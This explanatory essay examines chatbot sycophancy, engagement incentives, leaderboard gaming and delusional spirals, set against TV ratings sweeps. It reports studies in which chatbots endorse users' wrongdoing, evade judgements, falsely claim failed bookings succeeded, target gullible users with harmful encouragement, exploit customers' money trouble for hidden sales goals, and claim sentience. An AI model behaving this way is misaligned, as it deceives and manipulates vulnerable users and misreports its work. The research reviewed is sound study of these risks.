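Most research on sycophancy had measured whether a chatbot agrees with false statements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots endorse what the user has done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

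In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and that the park should have provided bins.

On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. They also endorsed harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model clearly took a side in about 1,400 of 6,560 replies.

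Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of flattery on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those it flattered rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right than those it criticised, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered.

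A warm, humanlike tone made no difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI system, although they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a human. The effect may have occurred because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings or expected return visits would pick the flattering one.

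Real chatbot makers have more options than the experiments tested, which did not include a neutral chatbot. The researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the 13% comes from people liking flattery and how much from them disliking criticism. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully might lose fewer users.

The figure also reflects only what people said they intended to do after one conversation, and they may tire of praise when they get it every day. Fortune quotes a guess by the journalist Kelsey Piper that flattering answers win side-by-side tests but that users hate constant flattery. That would fit the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident.

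### Softer judgements for people in distress

If chatbots endorse bad behaviour more often than people do, the reason might be different moral standards rather than a tendency to please the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by comparing each model with itself. They gave seven models the same Reddit posts both as stories about an unnamed narrator to evaluate and as messages from the user.

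One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When the user presented the story as their own, the model replied more gently that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When it also had information that the user had been feeling sad, it said that feeling satisfied was understandable.

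Across 200 posts about personal disputes, models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements they had made about a narrator. They rarely did the reverse. The instructions may explain some of this gap, since the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the narrator version, and people who describe a quarrel don't always ask for a verdict.

The effect of emotion is cleaner evidence, because the researchers changed only what they told the models about the user's mood. Saying that the user had been lonely had the largest effect, raising the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8, so almost any mention of feelings softened the models' judgements.

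On posts containing unpopular opinions, a user's negative mood more often led the models to stop taking a position than to switch from disagreement to agreement, which they seldom did. When GPT-4o had information that the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that became non-committal rose by 63 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this *evasive sycophancy*. Users notice it less easily than praise because a reply that avoids the question can look balanced.

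Claude changed little when the system prompt described a user's mood, but it became noticeably softer when users described their distress themselves. A test that used only the system prompt could have missed the problem.

Li and colleagues suggest that designs that put engagement ahead of honesty may strengthen these habits, but they didn't test this. A model trained on human writing could also have learned to avoid criticising someone who is upset, as people do.

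In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who might be especially exposed to such replies because they used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters. They valued a listener who was always available and didn't judge them, but they also described dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots although they knew the risks.

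The participants' explanations had much to do with a lack of alternatives. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot manipulated anyone. Despite the paper's title, the researchers studied users' experiences, not the makers' metrics, so they assume rather than show that the chatbots were optimised for engagement.

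### Approval, imitation or a retention target

Sycophancy appeared in language models before most companies had chatbot users to retain. A 2022 Anthropic study, summarised in the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, found that training on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it. Anthropic didn't release its chatbot Claude to the public until 2023, so a target for returning users is unlikely to have caused the sycophancy. The finding also suggests that models were sycophantic before the feedback training, perhaps because they had learned it from human writing. A second Anthropic study, in 2023, found that assistants trained on feedback repeated users' mistakes and adapted their answers to users' beliefs.

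Flattery appears in a range of models, which also suggests a common cause. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Their makers receive no usage records from downloaded copies. This is only weak evidence, because several of the same companies also run their own chatbots and could train on data from them.

Approval training explains flattery better than it explains teasers. A rater comparing two replies may well prefer the one with more praise. A reply that withholds the stylists' mistake is less useful than one that names it, so a rater has little reason to prefer the teaser unless it reads like a friendly offer. Rewarding the chatbot when the user sends another message would favour the teaser directly. Teasers therefore suggest an engagement target more than the other two habits do, although the only test of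 their origin points to a system prompt rather than training.

Imitation could partly explain all three. Headlines that promise one simple trick are common on the internet, and a model asked to play a devoted partner can copy the many lovers in romantic fiction who beg each other not to go.

A company that picks versions of its chatbot by A/B test may select for flattery without knowing it. People arguing about intent often overlook this possibility and assume that a company either planned a habit or had nothing to do with it. If staff later found out and kept the version anyway, the flattery would have become a deliberate choice.

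### What users believe

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. Many users believed that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable, to keep people using it and to attract subscribers. One compared it with social media. Others blamed training on human ratings, or a society that prefers agreement to facts. Some blamed users themselves, for rewarding praise or for asking questions that made their preferred answer obvious.

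These theories show what users believe, but few of the writers could have known how OpenAI made its decisions. One cited as evidence a GPT-4o system prompt instructing the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the prompt is genuine, somebody at OpenAI chose to make the model adapt to its users. But the instruction doesn't include a reason, and OpenAI may have wanted to make conversations pleasant, to bring people back, or both.

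Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate opinion, and found positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in about 10% of the discussion and serious concerns in about 9.5%. Some people wrote that ChatGPT's reassurance had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. The researchers had searched a single forum for words related to flattery, so these figures can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. But they do show that a user who returns to a flattering chatbot may be getting something they value, even if the flattery makes them a worse judge of their own quarrels.

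### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A maker could investigate why a chatbot flatters users by testing the same model after each stage of its training. If the model already flatters after learning to predict text, imitation is part of the cause. If flattery increases after training on raters' choices, that would suggest that seeking approval contributes, and a further increase after adding a reward based on use would suggest that seeking engagement does too.

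Another approach is to train identical chatbots with different rewards and count how often certain habits appear in their replies. Meta's experiment with hearts came close, but it varied only the weight given to hearts. A new version could reward one chatbot when the user sends another message and the other when the user returns the next day. If only the first learned to tease and plead, those habits would depend more on which engagement metric was chosen than on whether one was used at all.

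The simplest test for the teasers of March 2026 is to run one model with ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the fix. Researchers studying companion apps could compare characters written by users with characters written by the company, or give one character to several apps. The likely cause of the pleading would be the character's script if the pleading stayed the same across apps, and the company's model or instructions if it varied.

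These experiments can't establish what anyone intended. That would take evidence of why staff proposed a change, which figures they saw before releasing it and what they did once they knew why people were staying. Journalists obtained some such evidence about the GPT-4o update by interviewing OpenAI's employees. Nobody appears to have published anything similar about the teaser endings or the companions' goodbyes.

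## Measuring in bursts and measuring all the time

Stations saved their stunts for four months of the year because they knew when households would fill in diaries. Chatbot makers collect usage figures every day, so if measurement shapes chatbots too, the effect should follow a different pattern. A simple model shows how the timing of measurement can change how big stunts are and how often they appear.

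### A model of stunts

The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Each week a station chooses how much effort, *s*, to put into stunts. It picks the value that maximises

*w·a·s* − *d·s* − *c·s*²/2

Here *w* is the weight of that week's ratings in setting advertising prices, *a* is the audience that each unit of effort attracts, and *d* is the loyalty the station loses by annoying its regular viewers. The last term is the cost of the stunts. It depends on *c* and rises with the square of *s* because a newsroom uses up its cheapest ideas first.

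The station should add stunts until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

*s* = (*w·a* − *d*)/*c*

If this is negative, the station should run no stunts.

Suppose the year's ratings have a total weight of 52, with *a* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. If all the weight is spread evenly over 16 sweeps weeks, *w* is 3.25 in each of them. The station chooses an effort of 2.75 in each of those weeks and zero in the other 36, for a yearly total of 44. If the weight is spread evenly over all 52 weeks, *w* is 1 and the station chooses an effort of 0.5 every week, for a yearly total of 26.

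| Assumptions | Effort per sweeps week | Year's total with sweeps | Effort per week, measured all year | Year's total, measured all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.75 | 44 | 0.5 | 26 |
| Stunts cost a quarter as much | 11 | 176 | 2 | 104 |
| The station doesn't notice lost loyalty | 3.25 | 52 | 1 | 52 |
| Both changes | 13 | 208 | 4 | 208 |
| Stunts cost three times as much loyalty | 1.75 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

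In this model, year-round measurement always removes the spike in stunting, but it reduces total stunting only if the station accounts for lost loyalty. In a sweeps week, the extra audience is worth 3.25 per unit of effort, far more than the loyalty loss of 0.5. When every week counts equally, the extra audience is worth only 1, and the loyalty loss cancels half of it. A station that ignores loyalty does as much stunting as before but spreads it over the year.

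The cost of stunts matters just as much to viewers. If stunts cost a quarter of what they originally did, a station measured all year puts an effort of 2 into every week, not far below the 2.75 it previously reserved for sweeps.

The frequency of measurement can also affect whether a station notices lost loyalty. In most cities, stations once received the age and sex of their viewers only after a sweep, so a station that lost young adults in December might not find out until after February. Daily figures would show the loss sooner, though they could still fail to show one that built up over years.

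### Boston first, small towns last

Radio had already moved towards year-round measurement in the mid-1980s, when Arbitron extended its surveys to 48 weeks a year in the 75 largest markets, according to TVWeek's *TV Newsrooms Regrouping for People Meters* (2004). Managers complained about having to spread their promotional budgets over the whole year, then adapted.

Local television adopted people meters city by city. Boston became the first market with local people meters in May 2002, after Nielsen had run its old and new panels side by side for a year. Daily Research News Online's *Nielsen Media Research to Launch People Meter Service* (2001) describes the plan. Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and San Francisco were due to follow in 2004, and 25 markets were due to have the meters by early 2010.

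Meters were too expensive for small markets, so those markets kept using diaries. In September 2016 Nielsen (2016) announced that it would replace diaries in the remaining 140 markets, using data from cable and satellite boxes and other electronic measurement. After delays, it scheduled the last 137 to switch in July 2018, according to Next TV's *Nielsen Announces Delay Replacing Local-Market Diaries*.

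Meters changed more than the timing of measurement. According to TVWeek, critics said that diaries favoured heavily promoted stations, whereas a meter doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Promotion therefore became less valuable in metered cities, which in the model means a lower *a* as well as a more even *w*. So even clear proof that stunts declined in those cities wouldn't show that year-round measurement was the reason.

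### What managers said

Before the meters spread, Next TV's *Get ready for local peoplemeters* raised the possibility that the whole year would become one big sweep. But Gail Berman, the president of Fox Entertainment, said in Next TV's *Will Sweeps Be Swept Away?* that she hoped sweeps would "atrophy sooner rather than later".

The first reports from Boston suggested that the spike was shrinking. In *The End of Sweeps?*, Potter (2004) quotes Liz Cheng, vice president of programming at WCVB, who said the station got its "report card every day" and no longer saved its best stories and reporters for a sweep. TVWeek adds that Boston stations were spending less to promote sweeps stories. Potter thought the main obstacle to year-round stunts was their cost. For one stunt, a Dallas station had just compared waiting times at supermarket checkouts, which takes staff and time even if the result is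 trivial.

Stations in Los Angeles changed less after people meters arrived. The Los Angeles Business Journal found them still running sweeps reports on shops that resold returned underwear and on terrorists who might cross the Mexican border. Bob Long, an executive at KNBC, told his staff in a memo that people meters had weakened the "chokehold" of sweeps but not ended it. Marty Kaplan of the University of Southern California expected overnight ratings to lead stations to run sensational programming all year.

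WNBC in New York dropped its stunts and sweeps promotion in November 2003, before the city had people meters, and its ratings slumped. Its general manager partly blamed "operational" decisions, which Potter takes to mean dropping the stunts. Under the model, WNBC should have waited, because *w* was still high in sweeps weeks. The model also leaves out competition, and WNBC's rivals were still running stunts. But this was one station in one month, and its ratings could have fallen for other reasons.

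The best-known statement of the new attitude is weak evidence about the effect of people meters. In a Next TV article that appears to date from November 2009, Tim Busch of the station group Nexstar said, "we are in sweeps every day." Nexstar didn't subscribe to Nielsen's ratings at the time, so the meters are unlikely to explain its policy. An anonymous executive in one of the five largest markets told the same magazine that everybody denied sweeps still existed but still held stories back until November.

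Later accounts are similarly mixed. In 2013 the news director of WPXI in Pittsburgh told TVNewsCheck that his station had a "52-week strategy", but he also gave staff gift cards and other rewards for good work during sweeps. Managers in that article attributed the year-round effort to smartphones and stiffer competition as well as daily ratings. WFTV in Orlando said in a comment in Adweek that it ran a modified "sweeps drill" all year and stepped it up during ratings periods.

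Differences between cities are more informative than any one manager's opinion. Next TV's *In Most Markets, Sweeps Still Matters* reported in 2012 that sweeps had lost much of their importance where people meters supplied daily figures, but still mattered elsewhere. The model predicts this difference. However, the article relies on what people in the business said, and a manager has good reason to claim that the station's journalism is excellent all year.

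The end of diaries also showed that sweeps affected stations that sold no commercials. Current's *TV stations are getting more data, bigger audiences* (2018) interviewed Ron Pisaneschi, general manager of Idaho Public Television. Stations like his had scheduled important series during sweeps because they could find out who was watching only in those months. Monthly reports let Pisaneschi schedule programmes at other times of year and discover, for example, that Thursday repeats of *Downton Abbey* were among the station's most popular.

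### The missing before-and-after study

Comparing newscasts before and after each city's change would give better evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The student theses on Chicago and Las Vegas both predate people meters in those cities. The Project for Excellence in Journalism coded more than 33,000 stories over five years, according to Pew Research Center, but the last sweeps week it covered fell in April and May 2002, just as Boston was switching.

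The staggered changeover would suit such a study well. A researcher with enough recordings could measure how much newscasts differed between October and November in each city, and check whether the difference shrank when that city got people meters. Cities that still used diaries would serve as a comparison. Smartphones and national news affected both groups, so they would be less likely to distort the results than in a study of one city. Until someone does this, the claim that continuous measurement flattened the spike rests mostly on managers' accounts.

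### Sweeps in 2026

The idea of a sweeps period has lasted longer than Kristen Kuebler expected. Kuebler, who worked for a research firm serving public television, told Current in 2018 that it would be dead by the end of that year. Nielsen's *Local Television Survey Dates 2025–2026 Season* (2025) lists a four-week survey for every month of 2026, leaving only four weeks of the year outside a survey. The November survey runs from 29 October to 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving.

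November has no special status on that calendar, but people in television still treat it differently. *Pittsburgh market rank drops (again); November sweeps ratings* (Owen, December 2025) compared the city's newscasts with those of the previous November sweep. WTAE had the most viewing households in five of eight weekday news slots, and most newscasts had lost audience over the year.

Nielsen's year-round measurement won't remove the spike as long as advertising agencies give the old sweeps months extra weight. Suppose half the weight in the model is now spread evenly across all weeks, while the other half still falls on the 16 old sweeps weeks. The station then does best with an effort of 1.625 in those weeks and zero in the rest, so the spike is still about 60% of its former height.

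On 31 August 2026, Nielsen also cut the time a household must spend on a channel to count towards its local rating for a quarter-hour, from five minutes to one. Nielsen said the old rule left out more than 24% of tuning events, according to PPC Land's *Nielsen cuts local TV tuning threshold*. The new rule gives a fuller record of viewing, but it may reward a station for attracting viewers who leave after a minute.

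### What the model predicts for chatbots

Chatbots have usage figures for every week, so the model predicts a steady habit instead of a seasonal spike. That habit could be strong, because a teaser ending takes only a few extra words, far less effort than sending a reporter round the city's garages. The maker may also overlook lost loyalty. Meta's week-long A/B tests, for example, are too short to detect trust that users lose over several months. The table's highest totals under year-round measurement occur when stunts take little effort and the losses go unnoticed.

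Computing costs have the opposite effect, because *w* is negative if an extra message costs more than it earns. The prediction therefore depends on what the maker gains from use, and a target for returning users can outweigh the cost of their messages.

The available evidence can't confirm that chatbots use engagement techniques steadily throughout the year. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps at one point in time. ChatGPT's teaser endings largely disappeared within days of the complaints in March 2026, which fits a product change better than a seasonal pattern. To test the prediction, researchers would need to send a chatbot the same requests every week for a year and count how often it used techniques such as teasers and praise.

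A chatbot's habits are also harder to confine to one period. When a sweep ends, a station can return to ordinary news, but a habit that comes from training persists until the maker retrains or replaces the model, or suppresses the habit with written instructions.

A company can still create its own window by setting a deadline, as OpenAI did with the year-end target in its "Code Orange" memo. The weeks before the deadline then count for more, much as the weeks of a sweep did.

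### Launches and public leaderboards

When an AI company launches a model, it does face a measurement period that it knows about in advance. In the first few days, journalists and customers compare the model with its rivals, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and public leaderboards. The company picks the launch date and usually knows which comparisons people will make.

Sweeps came at the same time for every station, but AI companies launch models on different dates. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records additions to at least one of its leaderboards on 18 days in September 2026. So the industry has no quiet season, even though each launch matters a great deal to the company behind it.

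Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the formula for reward models described earlier. Voters should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53% of the time.

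### The Llama 4 that topped the released one

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. One of them, Maverick, appeared in second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that the model in second place wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the LMArena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

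LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. That version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

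The case resembles a sweeps stunt, but viewers who raised a November special's rating had seen the special itself, while people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that had won the votes. Here *d* was close to zero, because a style that became tiresome in daily use couldn't drive away users who never received it. Meta still risked its reputation if people noticed the difference, and they soon did.

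### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a wider problem. The paper analysed data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Some companies were privately testing many versions under anonymous names, with no obligation to publish all the scores. The paper found 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

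The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good. To show the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with the same standard error, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high.

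Arena replied, correctly, that the difference between the two copies was within the published margins of error. But a company that can choose among its scores benefits from this kind of error, because it can pick the highest score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and estimated the benefit at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a result close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

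But companies don't usually submit identical copies. When Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Arena argued that helping a company find its best version is a good use of a leaderboard. Willison objected that companies have an incentive to game the system if they can quietly withdraw their other scores, and that the public loses useful information. Arena's argument works if the version voters prefer is also the best for users, but Maverick is a reason to doubt that it always is.

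Singh and colleagues also inferred private testing from how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so Google probably had several versions ready.

Companies can also use the contests to learn what visitors ask. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, which is built from similar requests. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, the paper's much-quoted gain of 112%. The extra data barely improved its performance on other tasks, which suggests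 that the model mostly got better at this kind of test.

Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its activity and accused the paper of reporting only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, much closer to Arena's figure.

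Neither side was disinterested. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

### How the leaderboard has changed

Arena has since adopted some safeguards. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the same one it will release. If the two differ, as they did with Maverick, Arena removes the listing until it can test the model again. Arena also began keeping a public list of retired models after Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had effectively withdrawn without notice.

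Their most important recommendations were to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions a company can test. Arena hasn't adopted either. Companies can still test several versions at once, when capacity allows, and receive the results privately.

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes gradually correct for luck. If a version starts 14 points too high on 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes should halve the error, and 27,000 should reduce it to about 1.4 points. By then, though, the launch publicity may be over. New votes also can't correct for a maker tuning its model to please Arena's voters, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes.

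Arena has also started to rely less on asking people which reply they prefer. Agent Arena, which it launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the files a model produces or have to repeat a request. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

These measures can also create perverse incentives. Agent Arena's original score for steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. Arena changed the score on 30 September 2026 to give credit for getting things right the first time.

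## One programme for everyone, a different reply for each person

Everyone who watched a sweeps special saw the same programme, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. The comparison with television is weakest on this point, because a business that can treat each customer differently has less reason to care what most of them would think.

### Pleasing an audience and pleasing each user

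Broadcasters could aim programmes at groups of viewers. Hamilton found that Fox showed more violent films during sweeps to attract young viewers, while CBS showed fewer. But everyone who tuned to Fox at nine o'clock saw the same film, whether or not it suited them.

Suppose 2% of an audience would approve of bad advice, such as encouragement to keep drinking, and disapprove of good advice, while the other 98% would do the reverse. A broadcaster has to give everyone the same advice, so even one that seeks only approval will give the 2% good advice, because the majority prefers it. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can win everyone's approval by giving good advice to the 98% and bad advice to the 2%.

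The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting chatbots to individuals but acknowledges the risk of manipulation. Propaganda has to appeal broadly, while a model with information about one person's biases and emotional weak points can select the argument most likely to work on that person. It might also gradually shift what the person wants towards whatever is commercially useful.

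### Training on feedback from a gullible few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would discover such a minority by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and supplied the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with it. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

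In the 128,000 opening prompts, users talked about harmful urges as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions. In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking software had failed.

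The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% sound advice. This still happened when the backgrounds didn't reveal that anyone was gullible, so the chatbot could learn from other clues.

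Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as the original. A random sample of 100 simulated users would include only about two gameable ones, and a general benchmark, which has no user backgrounds, might include none.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, although it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but the chatbots sometimes learned subtler tricks. The booking chatbot, for example, stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

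The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce this kind of targeting, but not that any company's training has done so. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the gameable ones to reward harmful behaviour. Real people may reward it less consistently, or give fewer clues that they will. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, so the result isn't limited to Llama. However, all the models they trained are small and old by 2026 standards.

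They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general, much as a broadcaster learns what pleases its audience as a whole. A user who leaves a thumbs-up, by contrast, may have spent the previous hour telling the chatbot about their marriage. Replacing raters' judgements with users' reactions, as Meta did in part when it trained on hearts, therefore changes what the chatbot is optimised for and also makes it possible to target individual users.

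Later work shows that newer models can use what people disclose against them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models everyday decisions with two options and recorded which one each model recommended. They then used the system prompt to give the model a secret goal of recommending the other option. In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the secret goal, but once it had the goal, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

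Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the secret goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The nine open-source models used what a customer said about money against them 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer mentioned money trouble than when the customer said money was no problem. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The models pushed the goal because they were instructed to make a sale, not because they had learned to from users' approval, so the study confirms only part of what Williams and colleagues found.

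*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health, with real stakes for the participants. Jiang and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have missed the problem.

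### Users who steer the conversation

A television viewer can switch channels but can't alter a programme. A chatbot's user influences every reply, because the model reads the conversation so far before writing the next message. Many chatbots also have a memory feature that saves details about the user and adds them to the text the model reads in later conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* notes that the cost of processing this text may limit how much can be added.

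Memory seems to make chatbots more agreeable. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models with and without user profiles and saved memories, and found that adding them lowered the models' scores for resisting sycophancy by an average of 61.7%. Researchers at MIT had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 queries each, and kept each person's conversations in one continuous record. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* distinguishes two ways of agreeing too much: failing to correct a user's mistakes and mirroring the user's political views and values.

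A chatbot that always agrees can lead even a rational user to badly mistaken beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even when the chatbot presented only true facts, it could lead this user to a false belief by choosing the facts that supported the user's suspicion.

Suppose someone gives their new theory a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. A chatbot then supplies six true facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the theory is right as if it is wrong. If the person treats these as a fair sample of the evidence, the odds double six times, to 64 to 9, and the theory seems about 88% likely. Television documentary makers can select facts too, but they can't choose them to fit one viewer's new theory.

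### Nineteen people's delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at real cases. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the records came through a support group, the Human Line Project. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

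They read samples of the records and drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, read together with the three before it. In a check of 560 judgements, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, but it applied the codes too often, and the raters rejected 39% of its positive judgements.

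Subject to that warning, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The researchers read every message that the model had coded as suicidal or violent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged them or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of these cases.

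After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The method can't establish that romance keeps people talking, although the results may suggest it.

The researchers compared messages that came at the same relative point in their conversations. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, while one halfway through a conversation of 20 has only 10. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Romance may have lengthened those conversations, but a long conversation also gives romance more time to develop. People who are lonely or already attached to the chatbot may also send both more messages and more romantic ones.

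The sample adds to the difficulty, because two of the 19 people supplied nearly half of the messages and there was no comparison group of users who came to no harm. De Freitas and colleagues could show that certain goodbyes prolong conversations because they assigned the goodbyes at random, but it would be unethical to induce delusions in randomly chosen people.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same 19 people, used the order of the messages to estimate who was influencing whom. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half.

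| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user affected the chatbot strongly at first, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written contributed most to sustaining the delusion. This suggests that a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still sustain a delusion it had already endorsed.

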